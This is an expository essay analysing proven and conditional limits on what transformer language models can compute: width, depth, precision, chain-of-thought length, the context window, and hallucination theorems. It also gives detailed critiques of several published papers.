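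Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universality does not come from training. The claim is formally sound, because one set of codes works for every program and every input. But the experiment did train the encoder, using the complete list of rules. The codes contain 15,936 numbers (64 for each of 249 symbols), while the correct outputs for all 1,857 rules fit into about 15,000 bits. The codes are therefore large enough to hold the whole rule table, and the system uses them at every step to round the network's output to the nearest valid symbol. The random network contributes a way of combining two codes that is varied enough for a suitable set of codes to exist.

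### Why universality does not measure ability

Lewandowski and colleagues think training improves programmability, their term for how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. In the conference talk *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans (2025) likewise says that combining informal language with formal computation in one model gives people new ways to bring out the behaviour they want, but does not change what is computable.

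Lewandowski and colleagues go further, arguing that the many studies in which language models fail at planning, logic or mathematics show that nobody found the right prompt, and are not evidence of an inherent computational limit. Their reason is that a universal system has a suitable prompt for every computable behaviour. They accept that computational complexity restricts what people can get from a model in practice.

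They are right that these failures do not establish a limit on what is computable, but their explanation would fit any failure by any universal system. If a network with random weights cannot add two numbers, that too is a failure of prompting in their sense. The proof guarantees only that a person can put a rule table in the prompt and a finished program in the queue. That is much less help than the word "prompt" suggests, since writing the program may be the entire problem. In ordinary use, by contrast, people give a model the whole question at once and expect it to work out the procedure.

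Universality holds for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 4-gram model, a random network with the right codes, and any model whose software can run Python. These systems differ enormously in what they can do for a user, so universality cannot measure their ability. Likewise, a laptop without accounting software is as universal as one with it, but it can't prepare a tax return. A language model is useful largely because it can supply some of the missing program, and none of these proofs measures how much it can supply.

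Cui and colleagues are more cautious about what such theorems mean. They write that Turing-completeness concerns only whether a function is computable under a specified encoding, not whether a model can acquire the solution, generalise it or use it robustly. They want researchers to state capability claims in terms of resource budgets and learnability. Their main claim is that context management affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does. This is correct if "power" means the class of problems the system can solve. But with a queue that can grow, a 4-gram model can solve the same class of problems as Gemini, even though it lacks nearly everything a user would want from Gemini.

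These results show that the finite-state objection fails for a fixed model with memory that can grow. They also weaken the case for scaling, because a small look-up table is enough for universality, so universality is no reason to expect more from a bigger model. Size can still make an enormous difference to how much computation a task takes. With a window of two symbols, the queue needs about a billion calls to move the head one cell to the right on a 1,000-cell tape. The transformer in the Notre Dame notes, which keeps its whole log in the window, makes the same move with one token.

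## How fast must width, depth and context grow with the problem?

According to the scaling argument, every problem size has a large enough model. For several kinds of problem, theorems now establish how large that model must be. Some of these theorems are fully proved, while others assume an unproved conjecture about computational complexity that most specialists believe. The theorems also assume different levels of numerical precision. Many assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits per value grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Logarithms are to base 2, so log n increases by one each time n doubles.

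### Looking up a mother's profession

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers prompts that list facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", then ask for the profession of John's mother. The answer takes two look-ups, and the second depends on the result of the first. In a single attention layer, the token "John" receives a weighted average of the other tokens, with weights that depend on how well each one matches "John". This can pick out the sentence about his mother but not the one about Helen, because the layer has not yet retrieved her name.

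The proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n professions there are n^n possible lists, and it takes n log n bits to specify one of them. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't determine at least one person's profession.

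An attention layer can carry only a short message of this kind. In each of the H attention heads, Faye's sentences contribute d numbers to the weighted average and one number to the total weight. At a precision of p bits, the message is H(d+1)p bits long, and the layer must make mistakes whenever that is less than n log n. In most models H × d equals the width, so width times precision must grow slightly faster than the number of people. This result needs no unproved assumption and holds at any precision. The guaranteed error rate for random lists is modest, rising from zero at the threshold towards one in three as n increases.

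GPT-3 has 96 heads of dimension 128 in each layer. At 16 bits, one layer can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, so the theorem rules out nothing for prompts about fewer than roughly 14,300 people. A prompt about that many people would far exceed GPT-3's 2,048-token window. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same argument to show that a single layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, also has to be wide to compose functions.

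### One more function, one more layer

With a second layer, the model can retrieve Helen's name first and then her profession. Chen, Peng and Wu (*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, 2024) study longer chains, in which each function's result is part of the input to the next. They prove that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions if its size Hdp, which includes precision, is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). For a fixed number of layers, the model must therefore grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. With L + 1 layers, it only has to grow like a power of log n. A single layer can also be enough if the model writes out the intermediate results. The limit for L layers was the first for transformers with more than one layer that did not rely on an unproved conjecture.

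The proof depends on the order of the prompt. GPT-type models are decoder-only, so each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues put the last function first and the question at the end, so what the model computes at the last function's tokens cannot depend on which of its entries will matter. The model must then collect the intermediate results one after another at the question's tokens, using one layer for each. In an encoder, where tokens can attend in both directions, the model can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, so the number of layers only has to grow like log L.

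The theorem establishes a trade-off between depth and width, but its thresholds are far too high to explain the failures of real models. At GPT-3's size, it starts to apply at about 10^85 tokens for one layer and about 10^1355 for two. Peng and colleagues had already found a much lower threshold for the one-layer case.

### Counting words

Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that one layer can count a token's occurrences perfectly at any text length by giving each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, provided that the layer's width is at least the size of the vocabulary. For example, a model with a width of at least four can count how many times "a" occurs in "a a b b a c c d a". An attention head that weights every token equally produces the values 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9 for the four letters, and the rest of the layer can compute the count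 for "a" from them.

In a narrower model, the letters have to share coordinates, so other letters affect the count for "a". Once the vocabulary is at least twice the width, some texts produce an error proportional to √n. Alternatively, the head can attend only to copies of the letter being counted. If there are c copies, each gets weight 1/c, and the model has to convert this back into c. Yehudai and colleagues show that to do this accurately, the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, needs a width proportional to n.

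A harder task is to count how many times the most common token occurs. For a single-layer model to do this, the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision must grow at least in proportion to the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is smaller. This bound is also fully proven, and it holds however large the feed-forward part is. The proof does not work for deeper models, because information can then pass between layers through every token.

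For deeper models, Yehudai and colleagues prove instead that the weights must grow. If the width d is smaller than the vocabulary size m, the model must be able to amplify small changes in its input by a factor proportional to √n × m^(1/d). They conclude that a large vocabulary requires large weights. But in a realistic model, vocabulary size has almost no effect on this bound. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 and a width of 12,288, so m^(1/d) is about 1.001.

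### How much text can a prompt call up?

A model that always picks the most likely token gives one output for each prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^m prompts of length m, so these prompts can produce at most V^m different texts. There are V^n texts of length n, so if n is larger than m, most of them cannot be produced by any m-token prompt.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends this to prompts made of arbitrary vectors, each of which can carry more information than a token. If the model rounds its values to multiples of ε and they stay within a radius r, a prompt of m vectors can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) outputs. Beyond d × ln(1 + 2r/ε)/ln V tokens per prompt vector, some texts are unreachable, and their share rapidly approaches 100% as length increases. The maximum length at which every text is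 reachable therefore grows at most linearly with the length of the prompt. The proof assumes finite precision but no complexity conjecture.

To test this, they froze several small language models and searched for vectors that would make the models reproduce passages from books. Success fell sharply once passages exceeded a certain length. As the number of vectors rose from one to five, that length grew almost exactly in proportion. The growth per vector was 8 to 20 times lower than the simple bound allows, and 5 to 11 times lower than a refined version allows.

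This limit applies to reaching arbitrary texts, not to how long one output can be or how hard it is to compute. A model told to count upwards from 1 can write a very long text after a very short prompt, and the answer to a hard problem may be a single word.

A second theorem covers prompts of any length. Under its stronger assumption about precision, a given transformer can produce only finitely many outputs. But the prompt length at which this limit starts to matter grows exponentially with width. It is more than 10^99 tokens for a width of only 100 and ten distinguishable values per coordinate. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the theorem with models that fail to copy strings much shorter than their context windows, but those strings are too short for the theorem to explain the failures.

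### What a fixed number of layers can do

*Perfect diffusion is TC0* calls a computation "inherently sequential" if it has many steps that must happen one after another, so that more processors would not help. In a forward pass, the number of layers limits how many steps can happen in sequence. Extra width only adds parallel work.

Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC0. These are the problems that layered circuits of gates can solve with the same number of layers for every input length n. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and it outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Attention mostly takes weighted averages, which a few layers of these gates can also compute. A transformer with fixed depth and log precision can therefore solve only problems in TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*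 (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that this remains true if the model's width grows as any fixed power of n, as long as its weights are easy to compute.

This ceiling is fully proven, but nobody has proved that particular problems lie above it. Most specialists believe that fixed-depth circuits cannot keep track of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements, or determine whether two points in a large network are connected. If they are wrong, a fixed-depth transformer might manage these tasks. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the fact that tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones. For encoders, they show that proving a comparable limit would also settle a long-standing open question about circuits.

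TC0 also contains sorting, the multiplication of long numbers, and matrix multiplication, the example that Marcus and bayesed argued about in 2023. Larger matrices require more parallel work, but the TC0 limit gives no reason to think they require more layers.

A theorem by Peng and colleagues does not apply to multiplying long numbers, although they suggest that it helps to explain why language models make mistakes on this task. They show that a computer can simulate a transformer of fixed depth with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer therefore cannot evaluate arbitrary logic circuits on large inputs, unless a widely believed conjecture about memory is false. Peng and colleagues count multiplication as an example of circuit evaluation, but they overlook that multiplication circuits are a particularly easy kind, which the theorem does not cover.

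### Doubling the input for four more layers

Suppose five cups are rearranged by a list of eight moves. Following the moves in order takes eight steps. It is faster to combine them in rounds. The first round merges moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, at the same time, does the same for each later pair. The second round combines the four results into two, and the third produces one rearrangement with the same effect as the whole list. Sixteen moves would need only one more round.

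The same trick works for any finite-state machine. A table can summarize a stretch of input by listing, for every state the machine might start in, the state it would end in. The tables for two neighbouring stretches combine into one of the same size. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 layers can do this for inputs of length n (the brackets mean rounding up). Doubling the input length therefore adds four layers to this construction.

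They prove a similar result for networks of points. In each round, the model doubles the maximum length of the paths it can detect between pairs of points by checking every possible midpoint. The whole procedure takes 2⌈log n⌉ + 18 layers for n points. Both constructions need at least c log n bits of precision, for some constant c.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a model with 80 layers, the depth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, can handle strings of up to 440,000 tokens and networks of up to 2.1 billion points, and they call these limits "practically unbounded". The first figure is too high, because by their own formula 80 layers are enough for only about 262,000 tokens, and 440,000 tokens need 81. The base-2 log of 440,000 is about 19, so the construction may need more than the 16 bits of precision that many models use.

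The figure for networks has a bigger problem, which is the number of tokens required. For n points, the input needs n² tokens to say which points are directly linked, and the construction adds n³ blank tokens for checking the midpoints. For 2.1 billion points, that is about 10^28 tokens. A million-token window fits only 99 points, for which 32 layers would be enough. The construction also uses some attention heads that can read later tokens, which GPT-type models lack.

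Increasing depth is still a much more efficient way to solve these problems than increasing width. Assuming the problems are outside TC0, a fixed-depth transformer would need width that grows faster than any power of n. Under the same assumption, a chain of thought would have to grow faster than log n, because Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 when the number of written steps is proportional to log n.

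The extra depth does not require new weights. The main version of the construction repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers, so one set of weights handles every input length. In 2023, a commenter on *LLMs and computation complexity* asked how such looped models, known as universal transformers, would affect Marcus's conclusions. They weaken his premise, because a looped model can do more computation per token on longer inputs. They are also an exception to the rule that a deeper model needs more training for its added layers.

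Logarithmic growth is not enough for every problem. Some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, seem to need a long series of steps that cannot be combined in advance. For the hardest of these, even depth that grows like a power of log n is not enough, unless every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most specialists doubt.

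### Written steps are time, and the window is memory

To write a chain of thought of T tokens, the model runs T forward passes in sequence, so the number of tokens acts like running time on an ordinary computer. The context window acts like memory because it limits how much of the earlier work the model can still read.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves unconditionally, by construction, that a single transformer can carry out any computation if the prompt describes the procedure. If a Turing machine takes t steps on an input of length n, the transformer takes a number of tokens proportional to t log t to do the same computation. Its precision has to grow in proportion to log(n + t), so doubling both the input length and the running time adds only a constant number of bits.

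In the other direction, and also without assuming a conjecture, Peng and colleagues prove that for some long chains of compositions, a single layer needs a number of written steps at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)). With the constant in their proof and a layer of GPT-3's size, this bound stays below one step until n reaches about 2 billion.

Qiu and colleagues' transformer keeps a complete record of the computation in its chain of thought, so its window has to grow with the running time. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang show that the window only needs to grow with the memory the task requires. Let s(n) be any amount of memory that is at least the input length n and doesn't shrink as n grows. They prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that transformers of constant size and precision with a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly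 the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve with tape proportional to s(n). The model can write any number of tokens, and its attention goes entirely to the best-matching tokens.

One half of the proof has a Turing machine simulate the system, as in the proof for a fixed-window model with a queue maintained by software. In the other half, Li and Wang use the window itself as the queue, without software. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, so the model preserves the tape's contents by copying each token as it is pushed out, changing it where necessary. The model must find the oldest token, so its positional encoding changes with the window length according to a formula. All other parameters stay the same.

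A smaller window can require the model to write many more tokens. Simulating one move of the Turing machine can take a full trip around the queue, so t steps with s cells of tape can take on the order of t × s tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a complete record of a computation with a million steps and a thousand cells takes a million tokens and a window of the same size. With the queue, the model needs a window of only a thousand tokens but may have to write a billion.

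The saving is greatest when a problem takes much more time than memory. One example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The memory needed to solve it grows as a power of the puzzle's size, while specialists believe the time grows faster than any power. Li and Wang also cite Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem that any computation of t steps can run in memory proportional to √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million cells before constant factors, although the computation may then take far longer.

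### SHA-1, 500 times in a row

Marcus's example of applying SHA1 500 times to "abc123" lets us compare width, depth and written steps on the same task. SHA1 pads a message and processes it in 512-bit blocks, one after another (Eastlake and Jones, *US Secure Hash Algorithm 1 (SHA1)*, 2001), and its output has 160 bits (NIST, *Secure Hash Standard*, 1995). "abc123" and each later hash fit into one block. A block takes 80 rounds of mixing, so 500 applications take 40,000 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before.

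A model that only has to answer Marcus's exact question can store the answer, which is 40 hexadecimal digits long. To answer it for any string of six lower-case letters and digits, a model could store a table of 2.2 billion answers. The table would take up about 44 gigabytes, or an eighth of the size of GPT-3's weights. Each additional character multiplies the table by 36, so a model that makes up for missing depth by memorising has to grow exponentially with the length of the string. For strings of twelve characters, the table would take up about 95 billion gigabytes.

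A deep enough model could instead calculate the answer in a single pass. At one round per layer, it would need 40,000 layers. One round per layer is optimistic, since each round adds five 32-bit numbers and the carrying alone probably takes several layers. Width is much less of a problem. The function works with a 160-bit state and a 512-bit block, so a width of about 1,000 should be enough. A standard layer of that width has about 12 million weights, so 40,000 layers would have 480 billion. The model would have less than three times as many weights as GPT-3 but more than 400 times as many layers. A looped model that ran the same 80 layers 500 times would need only about a billion weights.

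Combining neighbouring steps in advance does not help here. It works for five cups because there are only 120 possible rearrangements. To combine two rounds of SHA-1 before the first has run, a layer would need a table with an entry for each of 2^160 possible states. Nobody has proved that a much shallower network of reasonable width is impossible, but no method for building one is known. If none exists, applying the function 5,000 times would take ten times the depth needed for 500, even though the prompt is only one digit longer.

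A model of ordinary depth is enough if it writes out its steps. The state consists of five 32-bit words, but each round calculates only one new word and shifts or rotates the others. Each round also uses one word derived from the message. The model can write these two words as eight hexadecimal digits each, then a five-digit count of the remaining rounds. If each digit is one token, a round takes 21 tokens and the whole calculation takes 840,000, which fits in a window of a million tokens.

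A model that drops its oldest tokens could also manage with a window of fewer than 400 tokens, because no round needs anything written more than 16 rounds earlier. It would still have to write all 840,000 tokens, and this total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The smaller window also needs less precision, since labelling distances within 400 tokens takes 9 bits, while labelling 840,000 positions takes 20.

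At 100 tokens per second, the calculation would take about two hours and twenty minutes, compared with less than a millisecond on a laptop. One wrong digit ruins the result, so for an even chance of a correct answer, the model could average no more than about one error per 1.2 million tokens.

A model with about a hundred layers is therefore unlikely to calculate this hash in one pass, but with suitable weights it could succeed by writing out its steps.

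### Required growth, resource by resource

In this table, n is the length of the input or the number of items in it, t is the number of steps a computation takes, and s is the memory it uses.

| Resource | What it buys | Required growth | Proof and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, one layer | Information passed between tokens at once | Width × precision at least n log n, to compose two functions | Proved outright at any precision |
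| Width, L layers | The same, for a chain of L functions | At least a fixed power of n; with one more layer, a power of log n is enough | Proved outright, with precision counted as part of size |
| Width in place of depth | More parallel work | Faster than any power of n, to track the state of some finite-state machines | Conditional; log precision |
| Depth | Steps in sequence within one pass | Proportional to log n for finite-state machines and connected networks | Proved sufficient; that fixed depth fails is conditional; log precision |
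| Depth, hardest step-by-step problems | The same | Faster than any power of log n | Conditional; log precision |
| Precision | Telling positions and values apart | Proportional to log(n + t) if the model keeps a full record; constant if the window acts as a queue | Proved sufficient |
| Written steps | Time | Proportional to t log t with a full record; up to t × s with a queue | Proved sufficient; log and constant precision respectively |
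| Window | Memory | Proportional to s, and at least n | Proved outright in both directions; constant precision |
| Prompt length | Choice among possible outputs | At least proportional to the length of an arbitrary text | Proved outright for any fixed finite precision |

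## How much harder a problem can ten times more computation solve?

How much extra computation helps also depends on how fast a method's number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, ten times as much computation lets it solve a problem √10, or about 3.2, times as large. If it takes 2^n steps, each unit added to the size doubles the number of steps, so ten times as much computation adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, units, however large the problem already was.

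| Steps at size n | With 10 times the computation | With 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| n² | 3.2 times the size | 32 times the size |
| n³ | 2.2 times the size | 10 times the size |
| 2^n | 3.3 more units | 10 more units |

If each method can initially solve problems of size 100, a thousand times more computation raises that limit to 100,000 for the linear method and 1,000 for the cubic one, but only to 110 for the exponential one.

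The table describes methods, and the same problem can have several. If someone found a way to solve the exponential problem in 1.1^n steps instead of 2^n, the computation that used to solve size 100 would solve size 727, and each further tenfold increase would add 24 units instead of 3.3. With the old method, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add 10 units.

### The time hierarchy theorem

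In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer with more time can solve problems that it cannot solve with less. In the modern version of their time hierarchy theorem, if t₂(n) is a well-behaved function that grows faster than t₁(n) × log t₁(n), where n is the length of the input, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about t₂(n) steps but not in t₁(n). For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

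The proof uses a program D that reads the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for up to t₂ steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Any program that runs within t₁ steps will finish before D runs out of time, at least on long enough inputs, so D gives a different answer from it on some input. So no program within t₁ can solve the problem D solves. The factor of log t₁ covers the extra work of running one program inside another.

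So no fixed growth rate, whether n² or n^30, is enough for every solvable problem. But D's problem was constructed for the proof, and the theorem doesn't show whether any familiar problem can be solved within a particular limit, which is usually much harder to prove. The best-known open question in the field is whether P equals NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time growing as a fixed power of n. NP contains those for which it can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it.

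The theorem also concerns one program used at every size, and a program fails by its standard if it gets a single input wrong.

### Must agents fail on costly tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, apply the theorem to language models with an argument similar to one Marcus made in 2023. They calculate that a model of width d does about N²·d operations on any prompt of N tokens. If the prompt describes a task that takes more operations than that, they argue, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate", meaning it will produce false or nonsensical output. They extend this to agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision, and conclude that one agent could not reliably check another's work.

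A task can't be done in fewer steps than it needs, but Sikka and Sikka miscount both the steps a task needs and the steps a model can take.

They measured Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and found that any prompt of 17 tokens takes exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. The model's width is 3,072, so N²·d comes to about 890,000, which is about 120,000 times too low. Nearly all the operations go into multiplying each token's numbers by the model's 3.2 billion weights, and their number grows in proportion to N, not N². The N²·d term becomes the largest only for very long prompts. A task with n³ steps needs a billion steps when n is 1,000, which is less than 1% of the number of operations this model performs on 17 tokens. The number of operations therefore doesn't show that the model must fail at the task, though it may still fail because it lacks the depth or the right weights.

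The paper's theorem covers any task "of complexity O(n³) or higher" where n is smaller than N, the number of tokens in the prompt. This condition is too weak, because n³ can easily be smaller than N²·d, the paper's own formula for the number of operations a model performs. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, shows the problem. Two n×n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³ for every n. The model therefore has enough operations to multiply any matrices that fit in the prompt.

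The textbook method multiplies two n×n matrices in O(n³) steps, but that is only an upper limit on how many steps the problem requires. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing large matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81 steps. Later methods have reached about n^2.37, and nobody has proved that the exponent can't be arbitrarily close to 2.

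Sikka and Sikka count the operations in a single pass over the prompt, but a model that writes T tokens makes T passes, so its total computation also grows with the length of its answer. Their example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. For strings of length 20 from a set of two, that is about a million strings, or 21 million tokens. The list is too long for most models to write, but each token in it is easy to produce, and any other computer would have to write the same 21 million. The number of such strings is n^k, which takes only a few multiplications to compute, so Sikka and Sikka are wrong to claim that a model can't answer how many there are.

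Reasoning models seem to be the obvious counterexample because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. Sikka and Sikka "intuitively" doubt that they are one and leave a full analysis for later work. One of their reasons is that the model still produces each token with the same limited operation, and a step of the task may need more computation than that operation can do. But a model can divide a large step into smaller ones, and Qiu and colleagues proved that a single transformer can carry out any computation this way if it can write enough tokens.

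Their other reason is that models can spend far too few tokens on reasoning for many tasks. This is a good argument. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens, a million tokens are enough for 16 disks, and ten million are enough for 19. Each move is simple, however, so the puzzle supports the argument about budgets but counts against the one about steps.

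### Checking a route through twenty cities

Sikka and Sikka argue that agents cannot check each other. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of n cities. If one agent claims that its route is the shortest, they write, another has to compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities, that is about 6 × 10^16 routes.

Nobody who solves this problem professionally tries every route. A method from 1962 finds the shortest path through each subset of the cities, using the solutions for smaller subsets to solve larger ones. It takes about n² × 2^n steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. Ten times more computation wouldn't take the brute-force method from 20 cities to 21, because the extra city multiplies the number of routes by 20. With the 6 × 10^16 steps that brute force needs for 20 cities,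 the subset method could handle 44, if it had enough memory.

Modern solvers go much further by proving that no shorter route can exist. In a simple version of such a proof, every round trip uses two links at each city, so no trip can be shorter than half the sum of the two shortest links at every city. If the claimed route has exactly that length, it must be the shortest. Real solvers calculate much tighter limits and, where a gap remains, split the problem into cases. They have found and proved optimal routes for as many as 85,900 cities. Sikka and Sikka exclude such methods by assuming that the checker uses no bounds or heuristics, but an agent has no reason to accept that restriction. Every known exact method still takes exponential time on some inputs.

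Checking an answer can also take much less computation than finding it. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s how to test whether C is the product of the matrices A and B without multiplying them. His test multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same list. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so after twenty rounds the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, against a billion for the textbook method of computing the product. Matrix multiplication is Sikka and Sikka's own example, and it refutes their assumption that checking a task with n³ steps generally takes at least n³ steps too.

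An agent with access to a computer can also write any of these methods as a short program and run it. The processor then does the heavy computation, so the model's work per token no longer limits the task. Sikka and Sikka mention composite systems as a remedy, and they call it obvious that several language models working together can do more than one. They thereby concede most of what they claimed about agents, because an agent with tools is a composite system, and one agent checking another is two models working together.

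Their definitions also make the theorem hard to test, because they count a right answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the computation. A model that gives a correct hash from memory would be hallucinating by this definition. The argument still supports a narrower but useful conclusion. A model that answers at once, without tools or written steps, cannot have done a computation larger than its forward passes, so a user shouldn't trust it to have done one.

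### A problem that no model can solve

Computers cannot solve some problems, however much time and memory they have. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Suppose that some language model, with any software around it, could always correctly answer whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and asks the model whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the model answers yes and stops if it answers no. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the model answers, so the model is wrong either way and no such model can exist. The argument assumes only that the model runs on a computer, so it applies to models of any size.

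This proof does not rule out a scaling family that decides which programs stop, because each member of the family can have different information built in. For programs of exactly n bits, it is enough to know how many of them stop, and that number fits into n + 1 bits. A computer could run all 2^n programs side by side, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. So for each n, a small device with the right number built in can decide every program of that length, given an enormous amount of time. But no program can calculate the right number for every n, so no training procedure that a computer carries out by itself can either.

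Proponents of scaling can accept all of this, because "unbounded" capability meant at most what a Turing machine can compute. The limit applies equally to a model, a laptop and a supercomputer, but only when a method must answer every case correctly. Existing software can prove that many ordinary programs stop, and a tool that is allowed to answer "unknown" can avoid mistakes altogether.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

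Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a similar argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. They imagine a world in which a function f assigns one correct answer to every prompt. A model trained on examples of f hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one prompt differently from f.

The proof lists all the models in some collection, at all stages of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one prompt. To make each model wrong about infinitely many prompts, the proof instead chooses a correct answer to each prompt sₙ that differs from the answers of all the models from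 h₀ to hₙ.

The theorem is correct, but f is an odd standard of truth. Its answers depend on what the models output, and they needn't have anything to do with sharks, history or arithmetic. The theorem shows that every model gets some function wrong, but it doesn't follow that any model must get addition wrong, or any other function that people care about. The f in the proof is computable, so another model, outside the list, could reproduce it perfectly. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. That follows only if we expect one model to learn every computable function from examples, which no person could do either.

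Xu and colleagues also list problems that they expect to cause hallucination. These include listing all 2^n strings of length n, and deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, which is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard). Another is deciding whether statements about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison are true. Every method for this takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c, and this lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Ten times more computation therefore barely increases the length of the statements that a method can always decide.

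They apply this to scaling, arguing that all existing models run in time that grows as a fixed power of the prompt length, and that adding layers only produces a larger model of the same kind. This is right if the number of layers is fixed and the answer can't grow exponentially long. The limit also applies to other software with the same time budget, so it isn't specific to language models.

Xu and colleagues allow two exceptions to their main theorem. A model that refuses to answer does not hallucinate, but to be sure of never hallucinating, it would have to refuse every question outside its training data. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a search engine, a calculator or a program interpreter, because such a model learns about f from something other than examples. Even with these tools, it still can't decide the halting problem.

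### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

A set of inputs can be infinite and still very unlikely to come up. Suppose half of all prompts have one word, a quarter have two, an eighth three, and so on. Infinitely many possible prompts have more than 20 words, but together they make up only about one in a million of the prompts users type. A model could get them all wrong and users would hardly notice.

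Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept a slightly stronger version of the result by Xu and colleagues, but show that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough correct training examples drawn from the same distribution as the prompts. They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and the correct answers don't have to be computable. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

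The method in their proof is pure memorisation: it stores every question in the training data with its answer, and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. With enough data it rarely meets a new question, because it has seen nearly every short one and long ones are rare. If prompts are written with 27 different characters and only 1% of them are longer than ten characters, the formula in the proof gives about 2 × 10^19 examples as the amount needed to bring the error rate down to about 2%. That is about 40 million times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training text. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, but they show that without further assumptions about language, no other method could work with much less data.

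The two theorems are compatible, and neither helps much in predicting how often a real model will be wrong, though Suzuki and colleagues show that the number of possible errors is the wrong thing to count. A real model needs far fewer examples than the memoriser because language has a lot of structure, which both theorems leave out by design.

### Hard problems and good-enough answers

A method can fail the standards of complexity theory and still be extremely useful. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* applies this point to forecasts about AI. It reconstructs an argument that most tasks requiring intelligence are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. According to this argument, the agent's rewards are also only slightly greater, so building it would have small consequences.

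In one version, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This follows the n² row of the table. Doubling the ability to design multiplies the result's intelligence by √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. Branwen objects that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor just as intelligent. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computation fixed, while an AI could use more of it to design a better successor.

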